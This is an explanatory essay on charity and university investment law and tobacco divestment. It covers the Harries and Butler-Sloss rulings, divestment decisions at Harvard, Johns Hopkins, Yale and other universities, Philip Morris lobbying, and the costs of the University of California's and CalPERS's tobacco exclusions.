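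Richard Harries, the Bishop of Oxford, and two other priests brought the case against the Church Commissioners, whose charitable purpose was to support the Church of England's clergy financially. The commissioners already avoided investing in tobacco, gambling, armaments and newspapers, but Harries wanted them to be stricter about companies in South Africa. He asked the court to declare that the commissioners must take promoting the Christian faith into account and may not act in a way incompatible with it. The judge, Sir Donald Nicholls, decided only that the court should not make these declarations, because they were ambiguous and unnecessary.

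Lawyers remember the case for his general remarks on how charities should invest. These remarks were not part of the decision, so they did not bind later judges. But hardly any such disputes reach court, and trustees and regulators relied on the remarks for the next 30 years. Mr Justice Green (2022) discusses them at length in *Butler-Sloss and ors v Charity Commission for England and Wales and anor*.

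Nicholls started from the principle that trustees should seek the maximum return consistent with commercial prudence, since a charity with more money can do more good. He described three kinds of case in which trustees might depart from this principle, and expected such cases to be "comparatively rare".

The first was a direct conflict, where the business works against the charity's purposes. Nicholls's examples were a cancer research charity with tobacco shares, a temperance charity with shares in brewers, and Quakers with shares in arms companies. If the trustees were satisfied that there was such a conflict, they "should not so invest", even if avoiding the shares was likely to cost the charity a significant amount. He doubted that it would, because a charity that excludes one industry still has plenty of others to choose from.

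In an indirect conflict, the shares might drive away donors or make people unwilling to accept the charity's help. Nicholls told trustees to weigh that harm against the money they might lose by selling. The more they might lose, the more certain they had to be that keeping the shares would do harm. A board therefore needs some idea of what its supporters think. McVie said in 1996 that the Campaign's supporters backed its stand, and that September the charity commissioned a study of public attitudes to tobacco.

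Trustees have the least freedom to act on moral objections. They must not use a charity's investments to make moral statements at its expense. They may accommodate people who believe on moral grounds that an investment conflicts with the charity's purposes, but only if doing so poses no risk of significant financial detriment. The complicity argument on its own therefore carries little weight in English charity law. A trustee who thinks tobacco profits are shameful must show how they relate to the charity's work, which is easy at a cancer charity but harder at an opera house.

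Pension savings come under a different rule, which helps explain the British Heart Foundation's position. In *Cowan v Scargill* (1985), half of the trustees of the mineworkers' pension scheme came from the miners' union and wanted to avoid companies that competed with coal, but the court told the trustees to seek the best return for members. In 2020, Supreme Court judges approved a test that lets pension trustees consider other factors if there is no significant risk of financial detriment and they have good reason to think the members would agree. A heart charity's employees would probably have agreed to drop tobacco shares.

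Nicholls left it unclear whether trustees had to avoid investments that directly conflicted with their charity's objects or were only allowed to. In *Changing attitudes to ethical investment?* (2014), Roberts, the Charity Commission's head of legal policy, read the case as making it "an imperative not an option" to avoid such investments. But the commission's official guidance that year listed such a conflict only among the reasons trustees were allowed to invest ethically.

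### Two environmental trusts go to court

The question reached the High Court in 2022 because of climate change. Two grant-making charities of the Sainsbury family, the Ashden Trust and the Mark Leonard Trust, worked mainly on protecting the environment and helping people in need. The Ashden Trust had about £42 million and the Mark Leonard Trust about £22 million. Both had already sold their investments in fossil fuel companies, apart from single shares that let them press the companies at shareholder meetings.

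The trustees now wanted a portfolio in line with the Paris Agreement, the treaty that aims to keep global warming well below 2°C. Their policy excluded direct investments in tobacco, weapons and fossil fuel production. It also excluded heavy emitters without a credible plan to change, and most companies in the bottom half of environmental, social and governance ratings.

The Charity Commission's barrister pointed out that the ratings rule excluded more than half of all listed companies. The trusts' investment manager put the total exclusions at only 20.1 percent of what it could buy, though the trustees expected that figure to rise as companies published more about their emissions. The trustees aimed to earn 4 percentage points a year more than inflation but admitted they could not say how much the policy might cost. Nicholls had assumed that avoiding a direct conflict would cost little,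 which might not be true here.

Green ruled that trustees have discretion even when an investment directly conflicts with their charity's purposes. He argued that "should" means slightly less than "must". Nicholls had also refused to declare that the Church Commissioners may not act incompatibly with the Christian faith, which would have been odd if the law already forbade every conflict. A strict ban would also put trustees in breach of duty whenever they failed to spot a conflicting company, which seemed unfair when companies' emissions are hard to measure. Green added that if Nicholls did intend a ban, courts should not follow him.

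The argument from the word "should" is fairly weak, since Nicholls had said that trustees should avoid a direct conflict even at significant cost. The point about hidden conflicts is better, but it applies much more to climate change than to tobacco, because a cancer charity can easily identify companies such as BAT that sell cigarettes. Nobody in court defended the strict rule. The Charity Commission, the Attorney General and the trustees' own barrister all preferred to give trustees discretion, so Green did not hear the best case for a ban on the simple conflicts that Nicholls had in mind.

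The commission and the Attorney General objected that the trustees had not properly weighed the financial risk. The commission also complained that the trustees had not considered engaging with companies as shareholders. Green disagreed on both points and declared the policy lawful. He thought the trustees had the possible losses firmly in mind, and could reasonably believe that only a dramatic shift in investment would have an appreciable effect on emissions.

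### The balancing test

Paragraph 78 of Green's judgment summarizes the law in ten points. Put in the order in which a board might use them, they come to this:

1. The trustees check the charity's governing document. If it forbids an investment, they can't make it, and there is nothing to weigh.
2. They ask what would further the charity's purposes, because they have the power to invest only for that. Normally the answer is the best return at a suitable level of risk, from a diversified portfolio, after taking advice.
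3. If they reasonably think that an investment may conflict with those purposes, they can choose whether to exclude it. They weigh how likely and how serious the conflict is against how likely and how serious the financial effect of excluding the investment would be.
4. In working out the financial effect, they can count the donors the charity might lose, and the damage to its reputation, if it kept the investment.
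5. They are careful about excluding anything on purely moral grounds, since the charity's supporters and beneficiaries may reasonably disagree about morals.
6. If they have done all this honestly and with due care, and have arrived at a reasonable and proportionate policy, they have met their legal duties. Nobody can fault them merely because a court or another board would have decided differently.

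The test does not cover social investments, which charities make partly to advance their work directly and which have their own legal powers.

Step 3 has no formula, because a board can estimate the cost of selling in pounds but can't measure the seriousness of a conflict that way. The commission's barrister proposed that trustees first ask whether a policy risked significant financial detriment, and only then consider donors and the charity's purposes. Green refused to make financial loss a threshold, but he did say that a direct conflict is likely to be the most significant factor and that trustees should avoid one if possible.

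Step 4 changes the calculation for charities that depend on donations. Cancer Research UK raised £530 million from legacies, donations and events in 2024/25, compared with £11 million from investments and other income. Tobacco shares would have to be extraordinarily profitable to make up for even a small loss of donors.

### Reactions to the ruling

In its November 2022 *Update on investment guidance following Butler-Sloss case*, the Charity Commission endorsed Green's summary in full but said he had clarified the law without fundamentally changing it. It stressed that trustees do not have to exclude any investment and may invest purely for the best return. The commission has since withdrawn the update as out of date and refers trustees to its revised guidance, *Investing charity money*.

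Academic lawyers thought more had changed. Fry (2023), in *Ethical investment by charity trustees*, says that trustees now have broader discretion than previously understood. That is true for an environmental charity, which can now exclude a large part of the stock market because of a debatable conflict with its purposes. For a cancer charity, the ruling if anything weakens the duty to sell tobacco shares, because trustees who previously "should" have sold them whatever the financial cost now weigh whether to sell.

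Fry welcomes the ruling but criticizes Green for keeping maximum return as the starting point, because this encourages the mistaken belief that avoiding an investment always costs money. Fry also asks what counts as a conflict. The two trusts' founding documents allowed them to pursue any charitable purpose, and the trustees had chosen to concentrate on the environment and people in need, so the excluded companies arguably conflicted with the trusts' activities rather than their purposes. A cancer charity avoids this difficulty if its constitution names the disease, as Cancer Research UK's does.

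Somers-Joce and Koch, in *Butler-Sloss v The Charity Commission*, ask whether a charity devoted solely to relieving poverty could adopt the same climate policy, given that climate change affects the poor. They also argue that a conflict can exist without any financial loss, because a charity with contradictory investments may campaign less persuasively even if its donors stay. This credibility argument belongs in step 3 as well as step 4. Cancer Research UK's legal purposes include raising public understanding of cancer. If owning tobacco shares made people less likely to believe its warnings about smoking, that would harm this purpose directly, whatever happened to donations.

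### Two invented charities

Suppose a charity exists to prevent and treat gambling addiction. Its £30 million endowment includes £300,000 of shares in an online betting company, and its constitution does not mention investments. The company makes money from the people the charity treats, so the conflict is certain and serious. The charity's adviser expects the shares to return 9 percent a year and a replacement to return 6 percent, so selling would cost £9,000 a year. The charity also receives £2 million a year in donations. If keeping the shares reduced donations by half of one percent, it would lose £10,000 a year. The trustees should sell. In theory Green's test lets them keep the shares, but it is hard to think of a good reason to do so, except perhaps to keep a single share so that they can speak at the company's meetings.

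The answer is less obvious if the charity's whole £30 million is in an index fund that has 0.2 percent in betting companies. That holding is worth only £60,000, but if a screened fund charges an extra 0.1 percent a year, avoiding it would cost £30,000 every year. The conflict is just as plain as before, so on the strict reading of *Harries* the trustees would still have to switch funds. But it is much smaller and costs more to avoid, so under *Butler-Sloss* they could reasonably stay and press the manager for a cheaper screened fund, unless they had reason to think that donors would mind.

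A hypothetical diabetes research charity has £40 million invested. One trustee proposes to exclude every company that sells sugary food, including supermarkets and restaurant chains. The excluded companies make up 8 percent of the portfolio, and the adviser thinks that without them it might return 0.2 percentage points less, or £80,000 a year. One supermarket also raises £150,000 a year for the charity and might take offense at being excluded.

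The other trustees doubt there is a conflict. Sugary drinks contribute to obesity, which makes type 2 diabetes more likely, but type 1 has other causes. Supermarkets sell vegetables as well as sweets. The trustee who made the proposal adds that food companies exploit poor families, but under step 5 that exploitation can't justify the policy unless it has something to do with diabetes.

Someone suggests excluding only the makers of soft drinks and sweets. These companies make up 1 percent of the portfolio, and excluding them would cost about £5,000 a year. This seems the best choice, because they have the clearest link to the disease and the cost is low. But the board could also reasonably exclude nothing if it thinks the link is too weak. It might be able to justify the broad exclusion too, though it would need better evidence that supermarkets make diabetes more common. If the board weighs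 all this properly and votes for the narrow exclusion, the trustee who wanted the broad one could not get a court to overturn the decision just by showing that the broad one was also reasonable.

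## Universities that sold their tobacco shares and universities that refused

Harvard decided to sell its tobacco shares in 1989, Johns Hopkins sold in 1991, and Yale refused in 1991 and again in 1998. American universities had nothing like *Harries* to guide them, and each of these three gave a different reason for its choice.

### When Harvard sold, and how much

Harvard's Advisory Committee on Shareholder Responsibility, which reported to a committee of the Harvard Corporation, the university's governing board, raised the issue of tobacco shares years before students campaigned about it. By 1983 the advisers had informally concluded that Harvard should sell its Philip Morris shares, then worth about $20 million, unless the company changed significantly. The Harvard Crimson praised them in an editorial and listed their complaints, including that there was "realistically no chance" of Philip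 Morris giving up tobacco, but Harvard kept the shares.

In 1988 the advisers objected to a report issued in response to a shareholder resolution on tobacco. Bernstein quotes them as saying that, given the work of its hospitals and laboratories, Harvard could not accept the report as "serious and ethical". Derek Bok, Harvard's president, said it was unacceptable to deny a link between smoking and cancer, but would not say whether he favored selling the shares. In July the Corporation's committee had written to Philip Morris and RJR Nabisco about their marketing abroad. The companies' poor answers became Harvard's official reason for giving up on engagement.

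Harvard divested in stages, so some writers date the sale to 1989 and others to 1990. The Corporation made its decision in September 1989, and Harvard had sold the shares by March 1990. Bok disclosed this in a May 18 letter to three public health students. Harvard Magazine's *Headlines from Harvard history, May-June 1925-1995* (2015) describes him as making public an "eight-month-old decision". The ban on future purchases came later in 1990.

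The sum is less certain because Harvard refused to disclose it. Published figures range from $3.5 million to almost $60 million, and the highest has the best source. Morgan's *SPH Students Urge End To Harvard Tobacco Ties* cites Harvard's financial report, which showed almost $60 million of Philip Morris and U.S. Tobacco shares on June 30, 1989, less than three months before the decision. A Massachusetts health official quoted by Lewin had estimated $25 million in 1987 and at least double that by 1990, which is roughly consistent with Morgan's figure. Blum and Daynard give $40 million without naming a source. The $3.5 million figure appears in *Derek Bok*, an entry in SourceWatch, an online encyclopedia about corporate influence. It is almost certainly a mistake, because Lewin reported it as the value of CUNY's tobacco shares in the same article as Harvard's sale.

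If the $60 million figure for Harvard's tobacco holdings is right, tobacco made up about 1.3 percent of its $4.68 billion endowment, a slightly larger share than in the AMA's retirement plan.

### Who persuaded Harvard

Blum and Daynard credit the sale to Philip Huang, a doctor studying at Harvard's School of Public Health and a member of Blum's group, Doctors Ought to Care. Huang made a radio advertisement accusing Bok of failing to lead on tobacco, and a student station broadcast it in the spring of 1990. Harvard had already sold its shares by then, so Huang cannot have caused the sale.

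Huang probably caused the announcement. When his group asked to meet Bok, Harvard declined because it owned no tobacco stock at the time, according to Kaim Lalji, a member of the advisory committee. Lalji added that nothing prevented Harvard from buying some again. Huang suspected that Harvard had sold for purely economic reasons. Bok then wrote to him that Harvard had no tobacco holdings, but did not make clear whether this was a policy. Huang told The Harvard Crimson 25 years later that he gave the letter to reporters, who pressed the university until it took a public position. His campaign may also have hastened the ban on future purchases, since Lalji expected the committee to ask for one within days of the broadcasts.

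Bok told the same newspaper that protest had played no part in the decision and that nobody had asked to meet him beforehand. His account is compatible with Huang's if he meant the September 1989 decision.

Bok gave a different explanation in a 2024 book, recalling that his wife suggested selling the tobacco shares and that he acted on her suggestion later that day. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2026), in *Divesting University Endowments*, treat this as close to an admission that Harvard breached its fiduciary duties, because nobody seems to have analyzed the decision. That is unfair to the committees, which had discussed tobacco since 1983 and had read the companies' replies. Bok's wife may have prompted only the last step. But Schanzenbach and Sitkoff have a point about the finances, since none of these accounts mentions anyone estimating what the sale might cost.

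Bok thought Harvard should not make money from products that greatly harm millions of people and do almost no good, and he wrote in the book that trying to pressure the companies into giving up cigarettes "would have been fruitless". His annual report for 1989–90 also mentions rising sales to people too young to judge the risks and to countries that did not require warning labels. Someone who thinks it wrong to profit from a harm might still keep the shares for a while if they offered a real chance of reducing it, but Harvard had written to the companies before concluding that its shares offered no such chance.

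Harvard did not apply the principle to all its investments. The university belonged to a partnership managed by Kohlberg Kravis Roberts, the Wall Street firm that had just bought RJR Nabisco for more than $24 billion.

### The Tobacco Divestment Project

Campaigners founded the Tobacco Divestment Project in Boston in early May 1990, a few weeks before the news from Harvard and CUNY. It was based at Northeastern University's law school, and its executive director was Brad Krevor. Edith Everett, who persuaded her fellow CUNY trustees to sell, was on its board with her husband Henry.

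The project took its moral argument to hospitals, universities and public pension funds. With the American Public Health Association, it planned to write to the deans of public health schools, then medical schools. It also wanted states to ban pension funds from owning tobacco shares, and by March 1991 four were debating such laws. According to Krevor, several foundations had announced sales, including the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large funder of health work. The Tobacco Institute replied that "there are no tobacco stocks", because investors could only buy shares in the cigarette makers' parent companies. The campaigners' objection still applied, since the parent companies' shareholders received the cigarette profits.

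The project played no part in Harvard's decision, which came before the project began, but Everett's work at CUNY succeeded. In 1991, Ron Turk, a student at the University of Texas, persuaded half of the regents to support selling the university's tobacco shares, with help from Doctors Ought to Care. The chairman broke the 4–4 tie by voting to keep the shares.

Rice University, in Houston, owned more tobacco stock than any other university in the 1990s, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society. Its president, George Rupp, defended the shares in 1990, saying that the dividends helped keep tuition down. The same argument would justify owning shares in any profitable company, and it holds only if tobacco did better than whatever Rice would have bought instead.

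### Johns Hopkins and its health mission

Johns Hopkins had much less money in tobacco. The Cancer Letter (1991), a newsletter on cancer research and policy, reported in April that the trustees had voted to sell their stocks and bonds in four tobacco companies, worth $5.3 million. The request to sell seems to have come through the university's Public Interest Investment Advisory Committee, which SourceWatch's *Divestment of tobacco industry funds* lists among the groups behind the medical schools' sales.

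The trustees said that tobacco shares were incompatible with the university's mission to spread knowledge about preventing and treating disease. Alfred Sommer, the dean of its School of Hygiene and Public Health, told the Associated Press that the school should not profit from tobacco when smoking was the greatest preventable cause of death.

The Hopkins trustees' argument is narrower than Bok's, which would apply to any decent investor, because it rests on their own university's work. It resembles the direct conflict in Nicholls's example of a cancer charity, although Hopkins also taught subjects outside medicine, such as history and engineering. A university without a medical school could accept the Hopkins argument and keep its tobacco shares.

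Hopkins has rarely made such exceptions. When its board voted in 2017 to sell its separately managed investments in thermal coal, Fox Business' *Johns Hopkins to stop buying stocks from coal producers* reported that this was only the third time Hopkins had barred a type of investment because of broad social concerns, after South Africa and tobacco. The tobacco ban covered direct investments, and by 2025 a Hopkins committee was reporting that the university had very few of those.

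### Yale keeps its vote

In 1972 Yale adopted the guidelines for ethical investing in *The Ethical Investor*, a book by the law professor John Simon and two colleagues. It soon set up an Advisory Committee on Investor Responsibility with two students, two alumni, two professors and two staff members. In 1991 the committee voted 7 to 1 against selling tobacco shares.

Yale's committee wrote in its report that selling would not stop the companies from making cigarettes and would be "a one-time symbolic act" that ended Yale's influence over them. The committee also expected lower returns and less diversification, which would leave less money for Yale's work, including on public health. Peter Schuck, the law professor who chaired the committee, later told the Yale Daily News that selling would have put Yale on a slippery slope toward selling its shares in companies that make other harmful products,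 such as alcohol. He wanted to concentrate on people who had not consented to the risk, especially the young.

Nina Morrison, the undergraduate member, cast the only vote for selling. She thought that owning the shares was inherently wrong and that a university should not finance its medical school with tobacco profits. Her colleagues had mostly answered a different argument, because under the complicity argument a university should sell even if the sale is only symbolic.

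Yale did try to use its shareholder vote, under rules from 1994 that it expanded in 1996, according to Yale University's *Ethical Investing Policy*. The committee was to support well-drafted resolutions asking companies to print health warnings on their advertising worldwide, stop advertising to minors, help enforce the laws against selling to them, and publish accurate information about harmful ingredients. The rules rested partly on the committee's finding that any social injury came from marketing and distributing tobacco rather than manufacturing it.

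That finding is hard to accept. Bad marketing puts more people at risk, but cigarettes also kill adults who buy them after reading an accurate warning. Simon made this point in 1998, when a committee of the Yale Corporation asked for his advice. He normally believed shareholders should try to influence a company before selling its shares, as he had argued about South Africa in a 1983 letter to The New York Times. He told Yale that tobacco was an exception because "cigarettes kill when they are used as intended" and the companies would go on selling them whatever their shareholders said, but Yale refused to sell its shares.

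Yale's policy on South Africa had been tougher than its policy on tobacco. In both cases it began by talking to the companies, but over South Africa it sold its shares when a company's conduct remained incompatible with university policy. Between 1978 and 1994 it sold shares in 17 companies, worth about $23 million. The possibility of a sale gave the companies some reason to listen. Yale seems to have set no such limit for tobacco, so Philip Morris could ignore Yale's votes without losing it as a shareholder.

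In the spring of 2001, Yale sold its $2.8 million of Philip Morris shares without adopting a policy against tobacco. Three years later its president, Richard Levin, could not say whether Yale owned tobacco shares, because outside managers chose the stocks. He still said that Yale had earlier refused to divest because it wanted to use its voice as a shareholder, but Yale could hardly put much pressure on tobacco companies if it didn't know whether it owned their shares. Yale kept the voting rules, and in February 2019 it confirmed that they also covered nicotine products that people don't burn, according to AASHE (2020), an association that rates universities on sustainability.

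Divesting from one product also did not lead quickly to divesting from many others. In 2018 Yale barred investment in shops that sell assault weapons to the public, but it did not go on to exclude every dangerous product. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff now count Yale as one of only three of the 25 largest university endowments that have a policy of significant divestment, chiefly from fossil fuels.

### How Philip Morris lobbied Hopkins and Yale

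Philip Morris sent representatives to both universities while they were deciding. *Selling off or selling out?* (Wander and Malone, 2004) reconstructs the company's efforts from its internal documents, most of which had become public through lawsuits. One of the company's directors, a former US cabinet member, was already a professor at Hopkins.

Philip Morris's talking points for its 1991 meeting with Yale's committee had a section called "long relationship with Yale", which listed more than $2.5 million and a tennis center from a former Philip Morris chairman, $1 million for the School of Management, and a possible $900,000 grant for a center on child development. The company also planned to use the slippery-slope argument and to cite Simon's letter about South Africa. It suggested to Yale and Hopkins that they could keep the shares and put the profits into research, coordinated with the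 industry's research organization.

Grants were a good way to put pressure on universities, because a university could lose more money in grants than by selling its shares. If Philip Morris shares returned five percentage points a year more than their replacements, selling a $2.8 million holding would cost Yale $140,000 a year, spread too thinly across the university for anyone to notice. The possible grant for child development was worth more than six times as much, and particular professors would know they had lost it. Medical schools had the most reason to worry, since more than half of those that answered the AMA's 1992 survey took research money from the tobacco industry.

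Wander told the Yale Daily News there was "no question" that the promise of funding and the threat of losing it had influenced universities' decisions. Schuck denied this, saying that the representative's remarks about grants offended him and that the committee cut them short. He would probably deny it either way, but company papers are better evidence of what Philip Morris intended to say than of why seven people at Yale voted as they did. The committee had respectable reasons of its own for its vote, and Hopkins sold after hearing a similar pitch. Fear of losing grants may have mattered more at universities where the question never reached a committee, though documents about lobbying would not show that.

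Wander and Malone also argue that Philip Morris benefited from persuading Hopkins to sell quietly. They call this "silent divestment" and regard it as a wasted opportunity for ethical leadership. The sale was hardly silent, since the trade press covered it and Dean Sommer explained it to the Associated Press. But their complaint matters if the purpose of selling is to turn opinion against the industry, because a secret sale can't do that. Bok had less reason to care about publicity, and Harvard waited eight months before announcing its own sale.

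By August 2004, according to UCSF's account of the study, at least five of the country's 12 top-ranked medical schools belonged to universities that apparently had not sold their tobacco shares. The Duke Chronicle's *Tobacco owned* (2005) names the universities as Cornell, Duke, Pennsylvania, Washington University in St. Louis and Yale. The count covers universities without a divestment policy, whether or not they owned tobacco shares at the time. Yale had sold its known Philip Morris shares by then, and a Duke spokesman said Duke had owned tobacco shares at some times and not at others, depending on its managers.

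### Dartmouth, Michigan and Pennsylvania

Dartmouth's trustees voted to sell the college's tobacco shares in June 2012, 17 years after a committee advised against it and 12 years after Michigan announced its own sale. In 1997, C. Everett Koop argued publicly for a sale against the dean of the business school, Paul Danos, who said that tobacco was "where the real growth is", according to The Dartmouth's *Koop, Danos spar over tobacco* (1997). Early in 1999, a group of medical students persuaded another committee to recommend that the trustees consider selling. Six days after the debate began, Dartmouth announced a controversial plan to reform student social life, and the trustees forgot about tobacco. The Dartmouth's *Investing Responsibly* quotes the vice president for investments, who called it "a classic case of an issue finding its way to the back burner".

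The University of Pennsylvania refused to divest from tobacco in June 2014. Its policy allowed divestment only from a "moral evil", and David Cohen (2014) explained for the board in *Statement Regarding Trustees of the University of Pennsylvania Position On Tobacco Divestment* that this meant something like genocide or apartheid. Tobacco did not qualify, largely because it was legal and Americans wanted to be free to use it. Faculty members had argued that marketing cigarettes to children in poor countries was evil enough to meet the standard. Cohen asked whether any of the roughly two dozen trustees wanted to propose a sale, and none did, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Trustees opt against tobacco divestment* (2014).

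Legality is a weak test of moral evil, since apartheid was legal in South Africa. The board could more reasonably have said that smokers, unlike the victims of apartheid, have a choice, though that argument leaves out addiction and children.

Pennsylvania adopted much of the divestment policy it rejected. It said its direct tobacco holdings were negligible and promised to tell new investment managers not to hold tobacco stocks in the university's name. It also said it would vote its remaining shares against marketing to minors.

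### How many universities really sold

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *University of Pennsylvania must end its investments in tobacco*, an opinion article from before the 2014 decision, listed eight other universities or university systems that had divested and said that Pennsylvania was conspicuously missing. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff think such lists give the wrong impression. They found that only five of the 25 largest university endowments had ever made a significant divestment from tobacco: Harvard, Johns Hopkins, Michigan, Dartmouth and the University of California. Only California still seems to hold no tobacco shares, because it created its own index fund that excludes them.

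The other four now invest, or appear to invest, through pooled funds that hold tobacco companies. In 2020 The Harvard Crimson found that Harvard owned about $98,000 of tobacco shares through exchange-traded funds, which are pooled funds that trade like shares. The public filings it used covered only about 2 percent of Harvard's investments, so the true figure may have been much higher. Dartmouth still required its outside managers to avoid tobacco in 2018, but at the end of 2025 it had more than $225 million in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies that includes Philip Morris International. The only evidence that Michigan and Hopkins hold tobacco shares is that they use outside managers and broad funds and do not mention a tobacco screen.

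These four universities probably changed how they invested for reasons unrelated to tobacco and did not extend the old bans to the new funds. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff say that the four have "reversed course", which makes it sound as if their boards had changed their minds about tobacco. Harvard's policy forbids buying the stock of companies that make significant quantities of tobacco products, and holding an index fund doesn't clearly break that rule. But Bok objected to making money from cigarettes, and Harvard still makes a very small amount from them through a fund.

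The audit probably misses some sales. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff could not confirm that Stanford divested in the 1990s, but The Duke Chronicle quotes a Stanford investment official, Linda Kimball, as saying "we pulled out because of the financial liability and risk". Stanford sold in 1998, when the tobacco companies were facing enormous lawsuits. It was trying to avoid losses, so it does not belong with Harvard and Hopkins, which sold on principle. Even if the audit missed a few more sales like this one, most rich universities never gave up tobacco on principle.

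### Could the university have spent the money?

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff think the universities that refused were mostly following the law. They argue that an American university may divest for nonfinancial reasons only if doing so is consistent with its charitable purpose of research and education, as the duty of loyalty requires. Prudence also requires that the effect on the whole portfolio be reasonable in light of that purpose. The trustees have to compare the cost of divesting with the likely benefit, and with other ways of getting the same benefit.

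As a rule of thumb, they suggest asking whether the university could lawfully have spent money directly on the same aim. An investor who accepts a lower return for the sake of a cause is in effect paying for it, so trustees who could not lawfully give money to a cause should not support it through the endowment either.

A health charity can usually justify refusing to own tobacco shares. A cancer charity can pay for advertisements that warn people about cigarettes, so it can also give up a little income to avoid owning the companies that make them. It does not have to show that selling will hurt the companies. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff predict that a court would let the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, sell fossil fuel shares because refusing to own them would express what the club stands for, even though the sale would almost certainly not affect the oil companies' cost of capital.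 Trustees must still invest prudently. If a fossil fuel ban cost an environmental charity an extra 1 percent of its endowment every year and left it with only ten investments, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff think its trustees would struggle to defend the ban.

A general university has trouble meeting the first condition, mainly because of its restricted gifts. Harvard's endowment contains more than 14,000 restricted funds. If a donor gave money for research in classics, Harvard could not spend it on anti-smoking advertisements, so by the rule of thumb it can't sacrifice that fund's returns to avoid tobacco. Trust law requires trustees to act solely for the purpose of the gift, and Schanzenbach and Sitkoff believe that even a costless divestment for some other purpose would breach this duty. Unrestricted money comes under a looser rule, which might allow a trivial cost. But most universities invest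 all their money together, so in practice they need to satisfy the stricter rule.

A charity might also meet the first condition, whatever its donors had in mind, if the activity it wants to avoid is so abhorrent that public policy clearly condemns it. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff would want the government to confirm this, as Congress did in 2007 when it encouraged divestment from Sudan over the killings in Darfur. Tobacco probably would not have met this test in the 1990s, when most students could legally buy it and many campuses still allowed smoking.

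Hopkins could make a better case for selling than the other universities that sold. If its $5.3 million of tobacco investments had earned five percentage points a year more than their replacements, the sale would have cost $265,000 a year, which a university with a famous school of public health could easily have spent on a campaign against smoking. On the same assumption, Harvard's sale would have cost about $3 million a year. Harvard also had a school of public health, but its president had not cited the school's work to justify the sale. Even at Hopkins, some of the lost income would have belonged to funds unrelated to health.

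The rule of thumb suits a board that is trying to achieve something by selling. It is less clear how it applies to Bok, who only wanted Harvard to stop profiting from cigarettes, because a grant can't achieve that. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff would answer that avoiding such profits is not part of a university's purpose. They may be right about the law, but they know of little authority on where to draw the line, and much of their argument is a prediction about what courts would do.

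They are also more skeptical about reputation than Green was in *Butler-Sloss*. They accept that a university might sell shares to keep the support of its staff, students or alumni, but doubt that it could prove the benefit or show that the benefit reached every restricted fund. A health charity has less to prove here too, because its donors gave for the purpose that the shares conflict with.

### Harvard's tobacco grants

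Harvard's School of Public Health kept accepting tobacco industry research money until 2002, and Harvard Medical School did so until 2004. Harvard allowed tobacco use on campus until 2014. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff accuse Harvard of choosing the least effective and least defensible response to smoking by selling its tobacco shares, when it could have banned smoking on campus or refused the grants.

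The charge of inconsistency is mostly fair. If it was wrong for Harvard to take dividends from cigarette sales, someone needed to explain why its health schools could take grants from the same companies. One possible explanation is that a shareholder gains whenever the company sells more cigarettes, but a researcher with a fixed grant does not, and the research might even help smokers. Many academics also think universities should let researchers choose their own funders. The University of California, which sold its tobacco shares in 2001, adopted a policy against banning researchers from taking tobacco money.

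A research grant does more for a tobacco company than a shareholder does. Malone said that the industry funded research to "buy legitimacy", and according to the Alabama archive, the industry used selected findings from the researchers it funded when testifying in court and before legislators. Buying Philip Morris shares from another investor doesn't help the company in these ways. Harvard therefore gave up its most obvious profit from smoking when it sold its shares, but it kept the grants, which were probably more useful to the industry.

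Harvard had no legal reason to sell its tobacco shares before refusing tobacco industry grants. Courts defer to universities much more on academic decisions than on investments, so by Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's account, refusing the grants would have carried less legal risk than selling the shares. Some universities started with their own campuses. After the regents in Texas voted to keep their tobacco shares, they banned smoking throughout the campus as a consolation. At Dartmouth in 1999, some people thought it would be hypocritical to sell the shares before the college had done more about smoking.

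But Harvard's tobacco grants were a poor reason to keep its tobacco shares, because a university could sell its shares and refuse the grants too. Harvard could have removed the inconsistency that way in 1990, and its health schools eventually did refuse the grants.

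## What selling tobacco shares cost in California, and whether it hurt the companies

Two of California's largest public investors have published estimates of what they lost by avoiding tobacco shares, which Harvard and Johns Hopkins seem not to have done. The University of California estimated in 2009 that staying out of tobacco had cost it $377.8 million. The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the country's largest public pension fund, had lost about $3.7 billion by the middle of 2020, according to its consultant. CalPERS exists to pay pensions, so it had a weaker reason than a cancer charity to accept such a loss, but its investment committee repeatedly voted to keep tobacco out of its portfolio.

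### The University of California refuses to buy

The University of California had no tobacco shares to sell in 2001, having owned none for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Regents Drop Plan to Buy Tobacco Stocks* (2001). But its governing board, the regents, wanted to diversify a $52.9 billion portfolio and had begun moving money into two index funds that included tobacco companies. As a result, the staff planned to buy $55 million of tobacco stock. In January 2001 the regents rejected professional advice and told the staff to drop the plan.

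*Regents vary on reasons to possibly oust tobacco stocks* (Parke, 2001) reported that some regents considered selling because they thought tobacco was a bad investment, and others because they thought the university had a responsibility for public health. The regents also had reason to be wary of experts, because their investment consultant did a 1997 study of tobacco divestment with money from Philip Morris, according to a company document described in *Divestment report being questioned* (Parke, 2001). Even so, expecting good returns from tobacco was not necessarily wrong, and tobacco shares did extremely well over the next 15 years.

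The $377.8 million estimate is nearly seven times the planned purchase. Tobacco shares could hardly have beaten the market by that much in eight years, so the estimate presumably covers all the tobacco shares the university would have acquired as it put more money into index funds.

### CalPERS sells, and keeps voting not to buy back

CalPERS decided to sell in October 2000, mainly because it expected tobacco to be a bad investment. Tobacco share prices had fallen by more than 45 percent in two years, and the companies faced a lawsuit that could lead to enormous punitive damages. CalPERS sold the shares that its own staff managed but let outside managers keep theirs. The trading costs were only about $1.4 million, according to CalPERS's *Review of Tobacco Restrictions* (2016).

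The industry survived the lawsuits, and between the end of 2002 and June 2016 a world index of tobacco companies returned 18.6 percent a year, compared with 7.4 percent for the world stock market. In December 2016 CalPERS's staff recommended lifting the exclusion. The fund had less than 70 percent of the money it needed for the pensions it had promised, and the staff did not think they could put social goals ahead of returns. Health groups, unions and 156 individuals wrote in support of keeping the exclusion, while two people wrote in favor of buying tobacco again.

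The committee voted 9 to 3 to keep the exclusion and extend it to the outside managers, who still held about $550 million in tobacco. Most members again gave financial reasons, such as regulation and the decline of smoking, according to the Associated Press' *CalPERS to sell all tobacco stocks* (2016). Because of this second sale, some accounts, including CalMatters (2026), date CalPERS's exit from tobacco to 2016.

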